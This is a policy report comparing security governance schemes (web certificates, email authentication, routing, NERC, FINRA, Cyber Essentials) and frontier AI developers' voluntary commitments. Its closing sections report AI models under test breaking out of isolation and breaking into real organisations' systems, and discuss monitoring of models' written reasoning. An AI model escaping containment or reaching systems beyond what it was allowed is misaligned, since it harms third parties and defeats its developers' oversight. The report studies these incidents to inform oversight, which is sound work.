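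Part of the fall came from a change in who issues certificates. By 2017 three authorities had signed 80% of the certificates in use and made almost no errors. The largest, the free and automated service Let's Encrypt, had made 13 errors in 37 million certificates. The number of faulty certificates also dropped, from about 287,000 to 23,000 a year, so growth in good certificates can't explain the whole fall.

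It is harder to say how much of the improvement the browser makers caused. Nearly all of it came before 2017, when Chrome announced that it would require logging and moved against Symantec. The threat of removal already existed, because browsers had dropped the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 after hackers broke into it. The written requirements were also new at the start of the period, but every public certificate authority had to follow them, so there is no comparison group.

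The automatic checks also miss the most dangerous failure, which is an authority issuing a certificate without confirming that its customer controls the domain. They can only detect visible errors, such as a missing field or an impossible domain name. Kumar and colleagues argue that these errors still indicate how well an authority is managed. Among the 16 issuing organisations with more than 100,000 certificates, five of the six with the highest error rates belonged to Symantec or WoSign, a Chinese authority that browsers had also removed. This suggests a link between visible errors and poor management, but the evidence comes from only two companies.

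Enforcement looked weaker among small authorities. Nearly half of all issuing organisations had errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and most of these had issued fewer than 1,000 certificates. The exact share is uncertain because a later correction to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* cleared several organisations that software bugs had wrongly placed among the worst. Kumar and colleagues found hardly any public discussion of the small authorities with high error rates. Browser makers and volunteers had sensibly concentrated on the authorities that most people rely on, but small authorities also pose a risk because even a tiny one can usually certify a bank's domain.

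### Email authentication before and after 2024

The "From" line of an email is no more reliable than the return address on an envelope. Three technical standards let the receiving server check it:

- **SPF** is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- **DKIM** is a digital signature that the receiver can verify with a key published by the domain's owner.
- **DMARC** requires one of those checks to match the domain in the visible "From" line. It also lets the owner publish a policy for mail that fails: do nothing, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

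A group that included Google, Microsoft, PayPal and Yahoo introduced DMARC in 2012. For years, as with chip cards, neither email senders nor receivers gained much from it until the other side took part. The computer scientists Hang Hu and Gang Wang found DMARC records on only about 5% of the million most popular domains in early 2018.

Google and Yahoo then made authentication a condition of delivery. From February 2024, anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses had to use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. Mail that didn't comply could be delayed, rejected or sent to spam. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com in May 2025, and Google began rejecting more non-compliant mail that November.

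DMARC spread quickly over the same period. EasyDMARC, a company that sells tools for managing it, counted valid records on about 27% of 1.8 million leading domains in 2023 and 48% in 2025. Adoption was already rising before the deadline, so the mail providers didn't cause all of the increase. They probably caused much of it, though, given that the standard had been available for over a decade and the penalty for ignoring it had just increased.

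Most of the increase was in the weakest form of the standard. Google and Yahoo accept a DMARC policy that tells receivers to deliver forged messages as usual. EasyDMARC found that fewer than 8% of the domains told receivers to reject forgeries, so many senders evidently did only what the two companies required. Authentication also doesn't stop a criminal who registers a domain that resembles a bank's and sets up all three standards correctly, so Google's 65% figure measures compliance rather than fraud prevented.

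### Routing, where nobody can exclude anyone

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. The routing system has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a network that announces someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, can attract traffic meant for them. The harm usually falls more on an internet provider's customers than on the provider, so the provider has less reason to pay for prevention.

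A group of operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. Members pledge to register their addresses in public databases and to filter false announcements from their customers. The Internet Society, a non-profit that hosts MANRS, sends members private monthly reports on how well they comply, but does not publish the names of those that fall short. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent check of compliance, and used public routing data.

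In May 2022, 95% of member internet providers' networks met the registration requirement, which was that at least 90% of their announcements match a public record. 83% met the filtering requirement, but many small networks did so only because they had no customers whose announcements they could filter. Of the 435 networks that did pass on customers' announcements, 69% let nothing improper through. None of the 24 largest networks did, although a perfect record is hard to achieve with hundreds of customers. *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members* (Du, 2023) put compliance with both requirements at 85% in November 2022.

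Members did better than non-members on several measures, though not all of them:

| Measure, May 2022 | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Address space in the stronger, cryptographically signed database | 58% | 30% |
| Small networks with every announcement valid in that database | About 60% | 25% |
| Large networks: median share of announcements valid in the older database | 64% | 84% |
| Medium networks that passed on no announcement contradicting the signed database | 91% | 92% |

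A selection effect could explain much of the members' lead, because a network has to meet the requirements to join, and careful networks can do so without changing anything. New members can also raise the average. Du and colleagues trace its sharp increase after 2020 to a new programme for cloud and content companies, in which Amazon, Cloudflare and others registered more than 1,700 blocks of addresses. The MANRS pledge had a real effect if these companies registered the blocks in order to join, but it made no one more secure if they would have registered them anyway.

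Earlier research that Du and colleagues cite found no evidence that members were more likely than others to block traffic with forged source addresses, a step the pledge recommends to internet providers but does not require. Members seem to stand out on what membership requires, not on security in general. This is equally consistent with membership improving their practices and with the pledge admitting networks that already met its requirements.

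A better test would follow each network before and after it joined and compare it with similar networks that joined later. The Internet Society gave Du and colleagues the joining dates, but they left a before-and-after study of routing incidents to future work.

There is better evidence that very little happens to members that break the pledge. Of the 46 internet providers' networks that failed the registration requirement at some point between February and May 2022, 35 failed it in every weekly check. But when Du and colleagues wrote to six large organisations about their faulty announcements, five replied, and two of those had found the cause and corrected the problem by the time the study came out. Staff at two of the organisations had never heard of the monthly reports. Some violations apparently last because the right engineer doesn't know about them, and publishing a list of offenders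 might get those fixed without any further penalty.

Many networks now practise a limited form of exclusion by discarding announcements that contradict the signed database, so a false claim spreads less far. But announcements for unregistered addresses still get through because there is no record for them to contradict, so a network can avoid this penalty by never registering. Refusing to connect to careless networks would be a stronger sanction, but it would also cut the operator's own customers off from part of the internet.

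### Comparing the three cases

| | Web certificates | Bulk email | Internet routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can exclude | Browser makers | Large mail providers | Nobody |
| Adoption | Every authority that serves the public web | DMARC on about 5% of popular domains in 2018 and 48% of a larger set in 2025 | About 870 member networks in 2022, roughly 1% of the total |
| Detection of violations | Anyone can search the public logs | The receiving server checks each message | Researchers can use public data; official reports are private |
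| Penalty | Warning pages, then loss of the business | Delay, spam folder or rejection | None in practice |
| Measured result | Errors fell from 12.4% to 0.02% in five years, with no comparison group | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail; few strict policies | Members register more, but selection may explain it |

Browsers and mail providers have more power than network operators, and they can also detect and exclude rule-breakers more easily. A browser checks a certificate in a fraction of a second, and if it stops trusting a certificate authority, the affected websites can buy certificates from another one. Similarly, Gmail loses little when it rejects one company's newsletters.

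### Who could play the browser's part for AI agents?

Companies that sell access to models are the closest to the agents. When a retailer's mail agent wants to send a message, the model usually produces the request, so the provider could see that an agent keeps writing to unknown addresses. It could also require customers to add an approval step and suspend those that don't. But the approval happens in the retailer's software, where the provider can't see it. The provider also loses revenue when it suspends a customer. A certificate authority that Chrome removes has no other way to reach Chrome's users, but a suspended customer can move to a rival provider or download an open-weight model.

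Cloud hosts can check deterministic controls more easily, because many agents run on their computers and use their networks. They could block outside connections by default, or require signed records of the running software in a format like TRACE. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all did this, few companies could ignore the requirement. But each would worry about losing customers to the other two, and all three sell their own agents.

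App stores already review software and remove apps that break their rules. Apple and Google could reject phone agents that ask for excessive permissions, which would protect many consumers. But store review wouldn't normally cover a company's mail agent, because it usually runs on a server and isn't distributed through a store.

The services that agents visit may be the nearest equivalent to Gmail. A bank or an online shop could turn away any agent without a verifiable identity, much as mail providers turn away unsigned mail. These services have good reason to be strict, because they suffer when a stranger's agent misbehaves. But they could check only the agent's signature, not whether its owner had given it too many permissions, so they might well end up with the agent equivalent of a "do nothing" policy.

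None of these companies is well placed to discipline the frontier developers themselves. The Frontier Model Forum resembles a CA/Browser Forum made up only of certificate authorities, the side that twice voted against shorter certificate lifetimes. Its members can refuse to serve a careless deployer, but OpenAI can't remove Anthropic's models from the market, and no developer will withdraw its own product as readily as Chrome stopped trusting Entrust. The large cloud hosts also have ties to the developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members of the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

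Browser makers also have conflicts of interest. Google runs a certificate authority and decides whether Chrome should trust it. But Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make their own trust decisions, so Google can't ensure that they all accept its authority. No comparable group of outside companies judges a frontier developer, and much of the risk arises before the developer has a product to sell. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal test, which app stores don't review and customers don't see.

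## Do industry-written rules work better with a public authority behind them?

A government can force out firms that no private company has the power to exclude. It can also make an industry's rules compulsory, approve each change to them and back the fines. The United States does this for electricity and stockbroking, where industry bodies write most of the rules and a federal agency supervises them. In Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, the government owns the security rules, but most firms don't have to follow them. Public backing clearly gets more firms to submit to inspection, but whether it makes them more secure is much less certain, because hardly anyone has measured that.

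### How grid security became compulsory

On August 14, 2003, several power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. The failure spread and left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. An industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), had voluntary rules meant to prevent this. A US-Canadian task force found that companies had broken several of them, and recommended making the rules compulsory, with penalties.

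A federal law enacted in August 2005 requires a body certified by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to develop enforceable reliability standards, including for cybersecurity, which FERC then reviews, according to the commission. NERC became that body. Teams drawn mostly from the industry draft each standard, and utilities and other interested groups vote on it. FERC can approve the result, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular subject, but it can't write the text itself.

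The security rules, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, date back to 2008 and cover matters such as who may enter a substation and how to protect the computers in a control centre, according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*. NERC still revises them regularly. In March 2026, FERC approved a new version of one standard, CIP-003-11, as NERC had submitted it (FERC, 2026). In September, it approved a revised standard on physical security, according to FERC's *Summaries September 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026).

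Approval without changes could mean that FERC mostly defers to the industry, or that NERC writes drafts it expects FERC to accept. In the second case, FERC influences the text before seeing it. Either way, a utility can't escape the rule by leaving NERC, whereas a company that dislikes what the Frontier Model Forum writes can leave the Forum.

### Audits, confessions and fines

NERC expects an organisation to report its own violations within three months of discovering them, and a delay can affect the penalty, according to Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019). NERC also carries out scheduled audits and spot checks.

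The audits seem to work partly by making companies look for problems. In one case in NERC's *Notice of Penalty* (2019), a utility found ten violations while preparing for a CIP audit. It reported all ten itself, but most of the reports came after the audit notice arrived. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the number of self-reported violations depends on how often auditors visit as well as on how honest companies are.

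The largest CIP penalty appears to be the $10 million that NERC imposed on one utility in January 2019 for 127 violations, or about $79,000 each. Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems* notes that many of the violations lasted a long time or involved repeated failures, and that the fine was more than triple the previous record of $2.7 million. Earl Shockley, a former NERC executive, told E&E News that the notice had shaken the industry.

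NERC did not name the utility. It and FERC normally keep violators' names confidential, to encourage companies to report themselves and to avoid showing attackers where the grid is weak. Willkie's *Major utilities sanctioned for cybersecurity violations* (2019) describes an exception, in which disclosures revealed that Pacific Gas & Electric, Duke Energy and DTE Energy had received a combined $12.9 million in penalties. Secrecy is easier to defend for a power station than for a web certificate, but it spares a careless utility most of the embarrassment and prevents outsiders from checking whether the same companies keep breaking the rules.

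Auditors depend on what companies tell them. In October 2025, FERC approved a settlement in which the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 for giving false information in a NERC audit. Such penalties are rare, according to an analysis published on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. That could mean that few utilities mislead auditors, or that few get caught.

### Paperwork and the edge of the rules

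A common criticism of the CIP standards is that utilities put their effort into documents for the auditor. FERC estimates that the paperwork takes 833,369 hours and costs $64.4 million a year across 1,492 organisations, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal notices. That averages about 560 hours and $43,000 each. A large utility would hardly notice the cost, though a small one might. The estimate doesn't show how much of this effort is wasted, because some of the paperwork is useful outside audits. For example, a record of who entered a control room also helps an investigator after a break-in.

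Critics also say that companies can narrow what the rules cover. Under the first CIP standards, each utility decided which of its own assets were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to those. In 2009 Michael Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry to question how few companies had listed any critical assets. NERC later replaced the utilities' own judgement with fixed criteria that sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact.

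Fixed criteria are harder to evade, but a company still saves money if its systems fall just below a threshold. An attacker might also do serious damage by disrupting many low-impact sites at once. According to a FERC meeting summary, the new CIP-003-11 raises the minimum protection for these sites, so the regulators evidently thought the old minimum was too low. A rule for "high-risk" AI agents would similarly tempt a company to classify its mail agent as low-risk to avoid the rule.

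The published record has plenty of information about violations but very little about attacks. According to E&E News, companies break the CIP standards more often than any other grid reliability rules. Utilities may be neglecting security, or the standards may contain more details to get wrong. Either way, the number of violations doesn't measure how many intrusions the rules prevented. As with PCI DSS, there is no natural comparison group.

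### FINRA's powers and its record

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees securities brokers throughout the United States. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, and others want to copy it for AI. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its members. Such bodies can investigate members, judge cases, impose fines and exclude a firm from the market, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A brokerage can hardly do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion is a far more serious threat than any the chemical industry's association could make.

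The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions. Cato argues that the SEC has gradually taken over much of the authority, moving "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room", though it accepts that some of this was justified. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours free markets, notes that FINRA has the equivalent of the judges who hear cases inside federal agencies. A private body with this much power over people's livelihoods needs public supervision, but close supervision makes it less of a self-regulator and more like an arm of the government.

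FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in its BrokerCheck database, which lets researchers study misconduct among its members. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that the share exceeded 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. The data covered 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

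Employers do punish misconduct, and about half of the advisers who commit it lose their jobs. But Egan and colleagues found in a 2016 draft that 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. If the other half stay where they are, about 72 of every 100 advisers who commit misconduct are still advising customers a year later. Egan and colleagues also found that people with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so the industry has good reason not to rehire them.

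This is disappointing for a regulator that can ban people from the profession, but it doesn't show that FINRA has no effect. Misconduct might be much more common without it, and nobody has a comparable group of brokers whom FINRA doesn't regulate. The differences between firms are more informative, because firms with persistent misconduct and firms with clean records operate under the same FINRA rules. Something other than the rules must explain much of the gap. Customers are probably one factor. PLANADVISER suggests that many small investors don't know the records exist, so a bad record does an adviser little harm with them. A public register of certified AI agents would have the same weakness if mainly security specialists looked at it.

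The records are also incomplete. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase customer complaints from BrokerCheck, and an adviser whose complaint was erased looks like a first offender the next time. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob later found that brokers who had won an erasure were more likely than the average broker to face new misconduct claims. The true share of advisers with past misconduct is therefore probably higher than 7%, although some of the erased complaints may have been false.

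### When the supervisor relaxes

A self-regulatory body can become more lenient without any change in the law. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA is moving certain firms from an examination every four years to one every six, and now gives advance notice of examinations as standard. FINRA has also expanded a programme that settles problems informally. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, wrote that the "right outcome" matters, not the number of cases or the size of fines.

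Cook may be right that small cases waste time, and FINRA could use that time to examine the riskiest firms more closely. But the figures he plays down are among the few outsiders can use to judge whether FINRA is doing its job. At a House hearing in March 2026, one critic called the broader overhaul of FINRA's rules a "path towards securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). The witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but under stronger SEC supervision.

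The industry also wants to keep the arrangement. In *HFSC Hearing*, SIFMA, the securities firms' trade association, called self-regulation a valuable tool for protecting investors, though it wants reforms. Brokers might support FINRA because customers trust a supervised market, or because the alternative would be stricter.

### Cyber Essentials, a public scheme for contrast

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 to protect organisations from common internet attacks. It has five groups of controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside assessor reviews it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds an independent technical test. Both certificates last a year.

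Most companies can ignore Cyber Essentials without penalty, but since October 2014 the UK government has required suppliers on some contracts to be certified, mainly where the work involves personal information or certain technology services. This has had a large effect on who joins. In a survey for the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 35% of users said the main reason they first got certified was a requirement in government contracts. A third of the contracts users had signed in the previous year required a certificate.

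Much of the scheme's reputation rests on tests at Lancaster University. Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, picked 200 known software flaws at random from public lists and modelled the networks of four small firms. They judged whether the five controls would stop an attacker from using each flaw with widely available tools. The government paid for the study and, in its 2024 evaluation, restated the result as the controls stopping up to 99% of such flaws.

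That figure is generous. In the later journal article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, 137 of the flaws applied to at least one of the four firms:

| Effect of the controls | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the attack | 95 | 69.3% |
| Stopped it partly | 40 | 29.2% |
| Did not stop it | 2 | 1.5% |

The 99% is the sum of the first two rows. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm remained exposed until the software's maker released a security update. The researchers also assumed that firms followed the controls almost perfectly, and they reviewed network designs and interviewed staff instead of running attacks. This was reasonable, since small firms can't easily spare their systems for a test. But the result is an expert judgement about what the controls should do, and PCI DSS assessments show that what firms keep in place can fall far short of that.

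The comparison also overstates the difference the scheme makes. The 2015 report found that all of the attacks would have succeeded without the controls, but few firms start with no controls. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 81% of UK businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had network firewalls. A typical firm that gets certified is therefore filling gaps in the controls it already has.

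The tests also didn't cover phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. In the year before the latest survey, 38% of UK businesses experienced phishing, and about half of the businesses that had any breach or attack experienced only phishing. The controls might limit the damage after an employee falls for a phishing message, but the Lancaster figures don't measure that.

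### Fewer insurance claims, or more careful firms?

Insurance data should be better evidence, because a claim follows a real loss. The government's 2024 evaluation cites a finding that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. By February 2026 the figure was 92%, according to the UK government's *Businesses urged to "lock the door" on cyber criminals*, which described it as "proving it works".

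This doesn't prove that certification made the difference. The firms that get certified may already have been more careful, for example because they had an IT manager who kept the software up to date. The insurance itself could also skew the data. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, says in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that certified organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get free cover of up to £25,000. If many of the certified firms in the data have this policy, some may forget about it or not bother to claim.

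The government's announcement also gives no method or number of claims, and it doesn't make clear whether the 92% compares total claims or claims per firm. It is presumably a rate per firm, as the earlier comparison seems to have been. The difference matters because only 5% of UK businesses say they hold a certificate. If 5 of every 100 insured firms had one and certification made no difference, the certified firms would still make about 95% fewer claims in total than the others.

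*Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a large wealth manager that asked its more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Security incidents fell by around 80%. This case partly avoids the selection problem because the wealth manager asked the whole network instead of relying on careful firms to volunteer. However, there was no comparison group, and the wealth manager may have introduced other protections at the same time.

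Companies' own accounts suggest a smaller effect. Users in the 2024 evaluation thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without getting certified. They may have overestimated this, since interviews also found firms that had discovered weaknesses through the scheme. Certification in a broader standard doesn't guarantee that an organisation has all the basic controls. Of 53 surveyed organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

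Selection can also make a scheme look worse than it is. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same organisations over several years, found that organisations were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls after a harmful incident. A survey at a single date could therefore find many recent victims among the firms with good controls, even if the controls work.

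The 2024 evaluation relied mainly on the views of 606 current and former users and 516 other organisations. The evaluators did not try to measure the effect on breaches, because attacks on any one firm are infrequent and firms are reluctant to disclose them. They considered surveying firms before and after certification, but chose a quicker design.

### Twelve years of voluntary adoption

Adoption is growing but still low. In the breaches survey, the share of businesses with a certificate rose from 3% to 5% in a year, and from 21% to 35% among large businesses. CyberSmart, which has an interest in the scheme's growth, counts 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026 (*Cyber Essentials Statistics*, 2026). That equals 3.3% of the number of private businesses with employees. The rate is 52% for large businesses and 1.4% for those with fewer than ten staff. The figure for large businesses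 is probably too high, because one company can hold several certificates and some go to charities and public bodies.

Far more firms report having the controls than the certificate. In the breaches survey, 24% of businesses said they had controls in all five areas, so at least three-quarters of those businesses had no certificate. Most of them probably adopted the controls for reasons other than the scheme, although 13% of the never-certified organisations in the 2024 evaluation had used its published guidance. This is modest evidence that the scheme spreads known practices to firms it hasn't certified, which the agent standards might also do.

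### What the three cases have in common

| | NERC's CIP standards | FINRA | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Industry teams, with a vote | FINRA | Government, with industry bodies |
| Outside approval | FERC | SEC | None needed |
| Who has to take part | Owners, operators and users of the main grid | Nearly all brokerages that serve the public | Suppliers on some contracts |
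| Inspection | Self-reports, audits and spot checks | Examinations every few years | Reviewed questionnaire; technical test for Plus |
| Penalty | Fines, up to $10 million | Fines and expulsion | Loss of the certificate and contracts that need it |
| Best evidence of results | Records of violations | Misconduct records | Expert review of controls; insurance claims |
| Not measured | Intrusions prevented | Misconduct prevented | Breaches prevented |

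Compulsory membership probably makes the most difference to adoption. All the organisations on NERC's register have to follow its rules, while Cyber Essentials has reached about one business in twenty in 12 years. The British government gave firms a strong reason to get a certificate where it made one a condition of its contracts. A government could do the same for the AI agents it buys without passing a law to cover every developer.

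A public agency with the power to approve industry-written rules can block the weak compromises that rival companies tend to reach. FERC can send a draft back, and the SEC has similar power over FINRA. But approval is only as strict as the agency wants it to be, and a government that favours deregulation may prefer a weaker text. None of the consortia writing agent standards has to submit its work to an agency.

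Inspection and penalties reinforce each other. The utility that reported its violations after the audit notice had a reason to fear the audit. Cyber Essentials has inspections but no fines, which seems to be enough for firms that need the certificate to win work.

Compulsory membership also makes a scheme hard to evaluate, because there are no non-members to compare with members. Regulators can create a comparison by introducing a rule in stages. For CIP-003-11, researchers could compare incidents at low-impact sites before and after the change with incidents at medium- and high-impact sites over the same period, as long as the rules for medium- and high-impact sites stayed the same. They would need confidential records from the utilities. A regulator of AI agents could build in a comparison from the start by applying a new control to some companies, chosen at random, a year before the others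 and requiring all of them to report incidents throughout.

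## Have frontier developers kept their voluntary security commitments?

Frontier developers have made three sets of safety promises to governments since 2023, with no penalty for breaking them. By the end of 2024, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published evidence of keeping about three-quarters of their promises to the White House, but less than half of those about protecting their models from theft. In the best-known failures of 2026, models under test broke into other organisations' computer systems. The companies had promised to test whether models could do this, but not to keep the tests contained.

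### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Two of the eight commitments deal directly with security. In one, the companies promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders, and access only for staff who need it. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. In the other, the companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws. In a third, related commitment, they promised red-teaming, which means attacking their own models to find dangers, including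 the ability to hack.

The wording left large gaps. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than those then available, such as GPT-4. On a strict reading, a company that never trained a better model than GPT-4 had promised nothing. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The main one was to write a framework for managing severe risks from their models. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its engineers follow it.

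### Scoring the White House promises

The White House created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own words. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators, one for each kind of protection. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

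| Company | All promises | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| Ten other companies, on average | 41% | 0% |
| All 16 companies, on average | 53% | 17% |

The scores of 33% for Google and Amazon are a calculation from the 17% average. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores fit 17%.)

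The score for protecting model weights is the lowest of all eight. Eleven companies documented none of the three protections, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. Some of the zeros are understandable, because several of the 11 companies mainly build products on other firms' models and have few weights to protect, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models. But Meta had still promised to protect those weights before release.

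The study's main limit is that it measures disclosure. The companies promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, but not evidence that they were keeping their other promises. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since details could help a thief. The 17% is therefore a minimum for what companies do. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each described two of the three protections, evidently without thinking it too dangerous, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zero scores.

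On the other security promise, which covers the reporting of flaws, the average score was 34%, and eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse here than it is for weights. A reward for reporting flaws works only if researchers know about it, so a company that offers one has good reason to publicise it. The low scores are therefore better evidence of a broken promise than the score for weights.

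The overall scores may also be too generous. Four of the 30 indicators concern labelling AI-generated sound and images, and many companies earned those points because they made no models that generate either. This can raise a company's score by up to 13 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for steps towards meeting a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child safety groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of some abuse.

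### Did the promises change anything before 2025?

The scores can't show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but developers advertise their models' abilities anyway.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with 41% for the others. Membership may have helped, since the Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. But the Forum's entry rules create a selection effect. All six members were also among the first seven companies to sign. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, about the same as the companies that signed later. This is slight evidence that signing early made little difference by itself, and it is even weaker because Microsoft hired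 most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

There is a better case that the companies' promise to share information with governments led to a new practice. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, direct access to their models. However, Wang and colleagues found nothing similar at the other 14 companies. If the promise had been the main cause, more of them should have done the same.

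Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it and which of those steps they would not otherwise have taken. This would be the most direct evidence that a commitment changed what a company did, although companies would have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

Disclosure about agents seems no better than disclosure about models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and finds that most developers publish little about evaluation or safety, two of the index's six categories. Even thorough tests of the underlying model don't fill this gap, because another company may later give the model access to a mailbox and shared files, and a customer needs to know how the whole agent behaves with those permissions.

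### How models under test reached real systems

According to OpenAI's technical report, the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a routine test, and they also broke into their developer's research infrastructure.

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked, without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later (Willison, 2026). The first public account therefore came from outside OpenAI, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

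OpenAI may have been warned about the security of its models months before the attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, according to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026). That is about one run in 23,500. The rate could be much higher among runs with a live connection, because the total includes runs in which a connection was only possible.

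Three Anthropic models, one of which the company never intended to release, broke into the real systems of three organisations during testing. In each case, Anthropic had given the model a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a hacker has to find hidden text by breaking into a practice system. The model was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the security company Irregular (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

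By late September, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### What failed, and what the companies changed

The isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models got past a barrier the company had built, so a stronger one would have helped. In Anthropic's first three cases, the barrier described in the model's instructions did not exist. Anthropic mainly needed someone to check the connection before the test began, which takes little effort and which a standard could easily require.

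Detection was also slow. Anthropic's first three incidents took place between April and July, and the company found them only when it later reviewed its records. A monitor that flagged any test run that contacted an outside address could have caught them within minutes. The models' conduct is harder to judge. Anthropic's models had reason to believe that their targets were part of an exercise, so a person in the same position might have attacked them too. OpenAI's models had to break through controls to get out, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

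These incidents did not clearly break the promises of 2023. The companies had promised to test their models for hacking ability, with outside help, and they were doing so when the incidents happened. Anthropic's use of an outside tester is the kind of practice that Wang and colleagues rewarded with a point, but the mistake occurred in the arrangements with that tester. The promises did not cover how safely companies run their tests. The Frontier Model Forum's brief had described the solution, sandboxes and network limits, a month before OpenAI's incident.

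In its technical report, OpenAI says it is adding monitoring and alerts, including monitoring of the reasoning its models write out as they work. It says it is also putting more effort into alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) and centralising its incident response. Monitoring a model's written reasoning may reveal a plan to escape before the model acts on it, but only if the model writes the plan down.

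Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened its security procedures and reorganised, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. If the summary is right, the halt is the most convincing of these changes, because a pause in training sets a frontier developer back relative to its rivals. New procedures are easy to announce, and outsiders can't readily tell whether engineers follow them.

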